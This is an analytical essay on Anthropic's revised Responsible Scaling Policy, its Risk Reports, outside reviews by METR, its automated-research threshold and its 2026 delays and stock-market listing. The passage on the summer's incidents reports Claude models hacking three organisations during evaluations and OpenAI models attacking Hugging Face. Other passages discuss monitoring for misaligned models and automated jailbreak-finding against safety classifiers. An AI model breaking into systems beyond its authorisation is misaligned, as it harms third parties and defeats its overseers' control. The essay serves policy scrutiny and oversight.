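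Some of the recommendations to the industry are much stricter than anything Anthropic had promised. For example, once AI can automate research, developers should be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded its own employees with access to weight-processing systems from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard. Anthropic evidently thinks protection against insiders will be essential, but it does not promise to have it in place by the time such models arrive.

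### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Anthropic lists its two remaining commitments to delay in Appendix A of the policy. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed such a model or is about to, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
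- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs overall.

In a third scenario, a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Williams and Freund welcome this provision because it could encourage companies to compete on safety.

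One careless rival close behind Anthropic is enough to suspend both commitments to delay, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not every competitor would be careful. Suppose four competitors are about to build such a model, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all four have them is only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴), and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they do. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

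The old exit clause also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a careless rival, so GovAI is right that the earlier commitments were conditional too. The two texts differ most when the facts are uncertain. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards if it could not rule out that a model was dangerous. Under Appendix A, it does not have to delay if it cannot establish what its rivals are doing.

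Neither commitment covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help make weapons. If a new Claude model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist but had not reached the research threshold, Anthropic would have to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model, but Appendix A would not require it to wait.

Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This answers readers who thought the policy might discourage other pauses, but Anthropic was always free to make them and still has no duty to.

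Mowshowitz concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, even if Anthropic follows the policy fully. He complains that the company promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He sympathizes with the difficulty of knowing every red line in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company cannot name any.

### Risk Reports and outside review

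In exchange, Anthropic promised to reveal much more about its decisions. A Risk Report must cover the company's public models and any internal ones that could pose significant additional risks, including those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must explain what the models can do, how well its protections work, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

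The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If the argument that other companies' models impose similar risks anyway plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must also approve the report. The LTBT did not have this power over the old exit clause. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the report publicly but cannot stop a release, and Anthropic can approve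 the report without waiting for their verdict.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic is still largely evaluating its own work. They would have liked it to promise a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or to require board approval before deploying models above a certain level. They also worry that other developers will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding similar reports.

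They worry most that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying deployment would provoke the same reaction. Chris Painter of METR has a related worry that, if no tripwire forces a decision, danger can increase gradually without any single moment of alarm.

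Defenders can reply that the old tripwires also gave staff a reason to find that no model had crossed them, so a company with tripwires might never raise the alarm either. This is partly why Drake Thomas and some other safety researchers welcomed the new approach, and why Williams and Freund came to view it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they saw the alternative as Anthropic keeping the promise on paper and using the exit clause when the time came.

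### Did the later versions move the thresholds?

Much of version 3 depends on its definition of automated research, because that definition determines when Appendix A applies and when an outside review may be required. Anthropic has changed the definition twice.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The second is easier to achieve, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the first meaning. It also added a second way to cross the threshold, by replacing the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost.

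Version 2.2 had also defined the corresponding threshold by the rate of progress, so the choice between the two meanings was a clarification. But version 3.1 also changed the baseline, from the pace of 2018 to 2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect now if AI were not contributing significantly to research. To meet the threshold in version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as both that expected pace and the best sustained pace Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much.

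Suppose, for example, that AI capabilities rose by 10 points a year on some scale between 2018 and 2024, and that this was the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. The last three columns of the table show how fast progress would then have to be to count as doubled.

| Expected pace now without AI's help | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year | 20 | 10 | 20 |
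| 10 points a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 points a year | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Version 3.4 therefore sets a bar at least as high as either earlier version did. The first row shows the case that prompted the change. If progress would otherwise have slowed to 5 points a year and AI keeps it at 10, AI is responsible for half of it, but the overall pace has not increased. Version 3.1 could have counted this as crossing the threshold. Anthropic explained that it should not count because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. That argument is reasonable if the only concern is runaway acceleration, but it is less reassuring to anyone who also worries about how much a company depends on AI to do its research, or about what would happen if the causes of the slowdown went away.

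Anthropic also changed how likely further acceleration has to be. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the assessment date of the next Risk Report, so critics have some reason to be suspicious. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company estimated in that report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. On that estimate, it would probably not have crossed the version 3.1 threshold either. It declared the stricter threshold met four months later, so the change did not put it out of reach.

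Version 3.3 lowered one requirement of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and raised another. Previously, a model had to help significantly with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Now the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19, but the model has to substitute for scarce experts through the whole process of designing and deploying the weapon. A model that made an expert team 50 per cent faster might therefore have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

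In a footnote, Anthropic says to compare the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. This prevents the company from excusing a dangerous model by pointing out that rivals' recent models already offer the same help. Version 1.0 had a similar rule against counting information from other companies' models.

Version 3.2 gave the LTBT more control over outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The trust can request a review of all or part of any report, even when neither of the usual conditions for review holds. It must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it. The power to request reviews partly addresses GovAI's complaint that the conditions for review were too narrow, though the reviews the trust requests can be private.

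Anthropic slightly weakened its internal checks. In version 3.0, it promised that separate internal reviewers would critique each report, while the current text promises only to "solicit" internal feedback. The changelog for version 3.1 mentions a change to how Anthropic uses this feedback, but Anthropic's web note on the same version does not.

### What the first two Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. METR reviewed the section on automated research, though the policy did not require an outside review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this.

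Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent.

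Five of the 16 participants initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) explained in its summary that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

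METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could run every experiment and speed up progress enormously while people still chose the overall direction.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR agreed because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating an important scientific field. But Anthropic could not have had that evidence from use when it decided to release the model, and it will never have it for models it uses only internally. The quality of the company's own evidence therefore matters much more for those models.

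The review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and published a second version of the review that reflected the correction. However, Anthropic had the power to veto publication. Although it neither used that power nor redacted anything, METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

The second Risk Report, published in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. It covered an internal model that outsiders might otherwise have known nothing about, and that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The report left out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released shortly before publication. Version 3.0 would have required Anthropic to cover every model that was public when the report came out, but version 3.4 allowed a cutoff of 15 July.

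A security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence. It also reports that the company revised its past assessment of ordinary chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months.

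The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* seems to describe this failure. About 50,000 people working for outside vendors had access to models whose biological weapons classifiers blocked nothing. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic could look for misuse only by reviewing the raw transcripts. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers, and Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

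Critics and defenders can both cite this episode. ASL-3 was the main protection that Anthropic had promised to keep whatever its rivals did, and part of it had not been working for a large group of people. Since version 2.0, the policy had allowed fewer restrictions for trusted users only if Anthropic controlled their access and monitored them, and it had done neither properly in this case. But outsiders learned about the failure because version 3 requires Anthropic to report when its protections differ from what it described.

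In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to have been sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it could have kept to itself. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but not that the company would reveal them all. His view of Anthropic improved somewhat, assuming it has not left out the worst.

METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but disputed the company's reading of the early-warning threshold. The August report also illustrates Painter's worry, because no rule required Anthropic to act when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

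### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the original wording of each goal, so readers can compare what the company promised with what it did.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal |
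| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April, with two projects |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Reported complete on 8 July |
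| Check that Claude's training and behaviour follow its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

The last of these is the most impressive. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submission on eight questions, each against three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. But the comparison was narrower than the original goal, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons and referred to the participants' collective abilities. Many people together may find a wider variety of jailbreaks than the best single submission contains. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial overall and plans to publish more details.

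The retired goal is the closest to a public failure so far. Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. It ran the check but stopped doing so routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also tested its arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it had intended. Anthropic retired the goal eighteen days after the deadline, while it reconsidered which targets are most useful for alignment.

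Anthropic has promised to try not to weaken its goals merely because it can't meet them. Stopping an unproductive check is consistent with that promise, but the incomplete testing is harder to excuse. On 19 October the Roadmap contained no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic had already loosened the alignment goal in July. Originally, it had to publish a new version of the Constitution within 90 days of changing the version it used internally. After the July change, which Anthropic called a clarification, the 90 days began only when it deployed a model trained on the new version.

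The security projects help show whether the old ASL-4 requirements were achievable. In May, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little work on the physical security controls included in the same goal. This is real progress, but it provides much less protection against states than the old policy seemed to require.

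Some of the remaining goals are easier to meet than they look. One, due by 15 January 2027, is for Anthropic to publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. The more demanding security goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to complete a strong majority of the improvements on a list.

### What the law requires

No law requires Anthropic to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic meets this requirement with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and wrote in version 3.0 that it would handle such legal requirements outside the policy.

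Critics call the compliance framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy. If they are right, nobody can enforce Anthropic's most demanding promises, because breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not by itself violate the duty to follow the compliance framework.

The voluntary reports could still have legal consequences. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A miscounted survey answer would probably be exempt, but a Risk Report that deliberately concealed a serious danger might not be.

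In Europe, the AI Act is binding, and Anthropic has signed its code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. GovAI notes that the Risk Reports contain information similar to that in the reports companies must prepare under the code and the quarterly reports SB 53 requires. Regulators are the main readers of the required reports, so version 3 adds most by making the analysis public.

SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons. Even if the old pause commitment had been in the enforceable document, Anthropic could have removed it by explaining why.

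## What Anthropic has done under version 3

Version 3 lets Anthropic go ahead in most circumstances, so what the company chooses to hold back is now better evidence about it than whether it follows its rules. When Mowshowitz criticised version 3 in April 2026, he said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and made a significant sacrifice to do so.

He set this test before most of the relevant events, so it is fairer than one chosen afterwards. Anthropic has since delayed releases, interrupted some training and put off the start of its next model. Whether any of this passes the test depends on what counts as a pause, how long it lasted and how much the company lost.

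### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. It first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, to defend against cyberattacks, while it prepared stronger safeguards against misuse. Amodei gave this account in his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been much more rational economically, and that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

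The policy did not require this sacrifice, Anthropic's largest known one under version 3, because none of its thresholds covers cyberattacks. Defenders can fairly cite the decision as evidence that the company will hold a model back without a rule. But the decision kept the model from most customers and did not stop Anthropic from training its successors. The cost estimate is also Amodei's own. Mowshowitz thinks that other considerations compelled several of the decisions Amodei lists, in ways the public could not always see.

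### Pauses after the summer's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic found this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and lists similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks.

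No rule in the policy required this pause either, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic than the Mythos decision. Almost any company would stop an exercise in which its product had just broken into other people's computers, and OpenAI also paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's explanation was worse than its conduct. Calvin points out that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

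### Access for outside evaluators

In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a three-step plan for developing AI more carefully. First, companies would give embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, the kind of access employees have. Second, democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Amodei reports in his second essay that it had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

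This goes well beyond the policy, which requires outside review of a Risk Report only in certain cases. In December, Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent. But he thought it had not been fully met in practice, because Anthropic and OpenAI had intellectual property to protect and were not giving evaluators the full access that "employee-like" implies.

An investigation by METR shows that outsiders given such access can measure a company's progress but may be unable to publish everything they learn. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*,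 carried by WSOC-TV. The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

### Anthropic crosses its research threshold

Anthropic disclosed its most important finding under version 3 in its stock-market prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph about the threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research.

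| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress |

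One day before the last of these, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and safety, that the model itself had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because a company can progress fast enough to cross the threshold even if no single model could replace its researchers. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who followed only the policy page could have missed it.

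Outsiders had suspected for some time that Anthropic was close to the threshold. METR calculated from the unredacted August Risk Report that progress was already 1.97 times the baseline, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. When METR published its larger investigation in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic announced its finding within days. It may have been responding partly to METR, but it had already warned investors on 2 November, before METR published.

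On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). "Activated" may suggest an emergency brake, but the policy contains nothing so dramatic. In version 3.4, Anthropic lists what it will do at this threshold:

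- carry out ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounties;
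- report on all of this in Risk Reports that at least one independent expert reviews.

Anthropic had started some of this work long before November and had already reported the jailbreak goal complete. It explains in a footnote that the list only summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents. Several of the items are goals from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic does not regard as hard commitments.

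A full outside review is mandatory only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models. Anthropic based its finding on models it expects to build, so it could argue that no existing model qualifies and that no full review is required.

The finding also didn't require Anthropic to slow down, because both commitments to delay in Appendix A depend on its competitors. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it had a clear lead. Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have restricted the model until Anthropic had at least ASL-4 security or equally good interim measures. This is the largest practical difference between the two policies so far, and it appeared less than nine months after Anthropic changed the rule.

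### The statement against self-improving AI

On the day of the *Financial Times* report, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. The statement also calls for limits on Anthropic's political influence. According to Techkoll, the signatories include the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, considers Anthropic the worst offender. He accuses its leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that self-improvement is the company's competitive advantage.

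Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", Anthropic's term for much the same strategy, as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. This supports Tegmark's description of the strategy but weakens his charge of duplicity, since investors could learn of it from a public document without a private meeting. The founders also told investors in a letter that developing AI safely might require slowing its progress, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which summarises a report by Gizmodo.

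More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office when the shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September, told reporters that it did not matter whether people invested, because "we have to stop RSI". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* also reports that he wants Anthropic to lobby governments and work with other companies for a complete ban. Critics who share this view object to recursive self-improvement itself, so even a costly delay would not satisfy them if Anthropic then continued to pursue it.

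### The slowdown of November

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after the listing. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

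Anthropic also used the time to reassign staff. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The repairs are good news, but they also show how much was still wrong with Anthropic's security after eighteen months under ASL-3.

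Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Reuters calls this a "speed limit" on self-improvement. The company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

The two-week wait probably slows research only slightly. Suppose that a new model lets researchers work 10 per cent faster. In two weeks without it, they would lose only 1.4 days of work, because they could still use the old model. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would mean losing six to nine days of work. Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security research, and the company decides which research qualifies.

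The six-week delay is more substantial. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, six weeks would be almost half of that lead. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that only Anthropic knew the original date, and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough to begin training. The commentary still accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

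That earlier disclosure also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least fifteen days before it declared the research threshold crossed, so that finding cannot have triggered the delay. The table compares the year's main measures.

| Measure | Date and length | Anthropic's reason | Did the policy require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering Mythos only to selected partners | February to June | To prepare stronger cyber safeguards | No |
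| Pausing some training environments and external cyber evaluations | Summer; several weeks for the training | To respond to unauthorised actions by its models | No |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Promised in September, begun by November | To allow independent scrutiny | No |
| Delaying pre-training | November to January, at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment | No, unless a commitment in Appendix A applied |
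| Waiting before using new models for AI research | Announced in November; 14 days for each model | To limit self-improvement | No |
| Holding back internal deployment and general releases | Announced in November | To let safeguards keep pace | Possibly in part |

The last entry is uncertain because Anthropic was holding back some releases until it had better classifiers against misuse, and the policy requires it to maintain its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. If those were the ones that fell short, the hold may have been partly mandatory. Everything else appears to have been discretionary. This is awkward both for critics who expected the company to do only what it was forced to do and for anyone who credits version 3 with the slowdown.

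### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

Calvin argued in October that Anthropic's conduct pointed in the opposite direction. Four of his nine items concern the company's growth: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and its announcement that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its development tasks. Two concern its rules, namely version 3 and its California compliance framework, which Calvin says has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The other three are the letter to Congress, the draft bill and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

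Amodei thanked Calvin for his scrutiny and, according to Mowshowitz, accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. He defended both rule changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued that the first four items were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace.

This answer is good on the chips but weak on research that AI itself accelerates. Within about three weeks, Anthropic declared that this acceleration had crossed the threshold at which it says the whole industry should have far stronger safeguards. Spending on such research may be ordinary for an AI company, but the research is also what the threshold was meant to detect.

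Some of the costly decisions Amodei lists are impressive. Besides the Mythos delay, he cites biology filters so strict that scientists joke about them and competitors mention them in sales pitches. Anthropic also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, even those operating through other countries. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) highlights this refusal alongside the four-month hold on Mythos. In June, Amodei called for governments to have the power to block model releases, which was still an unpopular idea. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for its principles, but only the Mythos decision involved holding back a model.

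Amodei also argued that a company at the frontier has much more influence over its rivals. In a footnote to his November essay, he conceded that companies not in the lead also have this influence "to some extent." Mowshowitz responded in December that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to risk accelerating everyone by staying first.

### Has Mowshowitz's test been met?

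The restricted release of Mythos comes closest to meeting Mowshowitz's test on length and cost. It lasted four months, and even he accepts that it was expensive. But it was already under way when he set the test, and it delayed a release rather than pausing development. The November measures are more like a pause because Anthropic put off training, but they are shorter, and other work continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

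Anthropic held back different things in each of these episodes, so they should not be added together as a pause of six or seven months. Amodei does not claim to have paused, and he still opposes a pause. On an ordinary reading, then, the test has not been met. If Anthropic extended the delay well beyond January while its rivals released better models, it would be much harder to deny that the test had been met.

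We also have little independent evidence about cost. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the November essay, but the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy it regardless of the essay. Revenue is no easier to interpret. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. That is slow growth by Anthropic's standards, and he blames it on unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

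Anthropic's actions so far fit parts of each reading. It slowed down several times without an enforceable rule, as Karnofsky's defence of flexible judgement suggests it might. It also crossed the threshold that once required ASL-4 security and kept going, as critics who regretted losing the old commitments had feared. Its longest delays were still short enough to leave it among the leading companies, as we would expect if competition limits what any company will do.

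Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but he also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Mowshowitz asks why Amodei thinks he would find out in time if he were wrong, and why he would then stop. The essay doesn't specify what result would show that AI can't be built safely, which makes the promise to stop weaker than the one Anthropic withdrew in February.

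### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, plus $26 billion in a private placement. Legal experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) worry that the company may now hesitate to make decisions that could lower its share price, such as delaying a risky model. Habryka expects the company to face more pressure to keep its competitive advantage.

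Ordinary shareholders can't easily compel the company to act. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its social mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. Mowshowitz expects a special class of shares to let the founders largely run the company until enough of them leave and the trust takes over. He considers the trust a good governance body, but not one that specialises in AI safety.

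The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School says that if the trust's directors wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its control. Each founder now owns shares worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them. The people who might need to insist on a delay would therefore lose a great deal of money if investors disliked it.

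Mowshowitz estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power and had $131 billion on hand. Even with the money from the listing and the private placement, it would need several hundred billion dollars more from customers or investors. A six-week delay does not threaten this plan, but a delay of a year or more might, and the old policy could have required one that long.

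However, the listing gives Anthropic one new reason to be candid, because a misleading prospectus can lead to lawsuits, while a misleading voluntary policy mostly damages a company's reputation. The public first learned from the prospectus that Anthropic had delayed its next model and crossed its research threshold.
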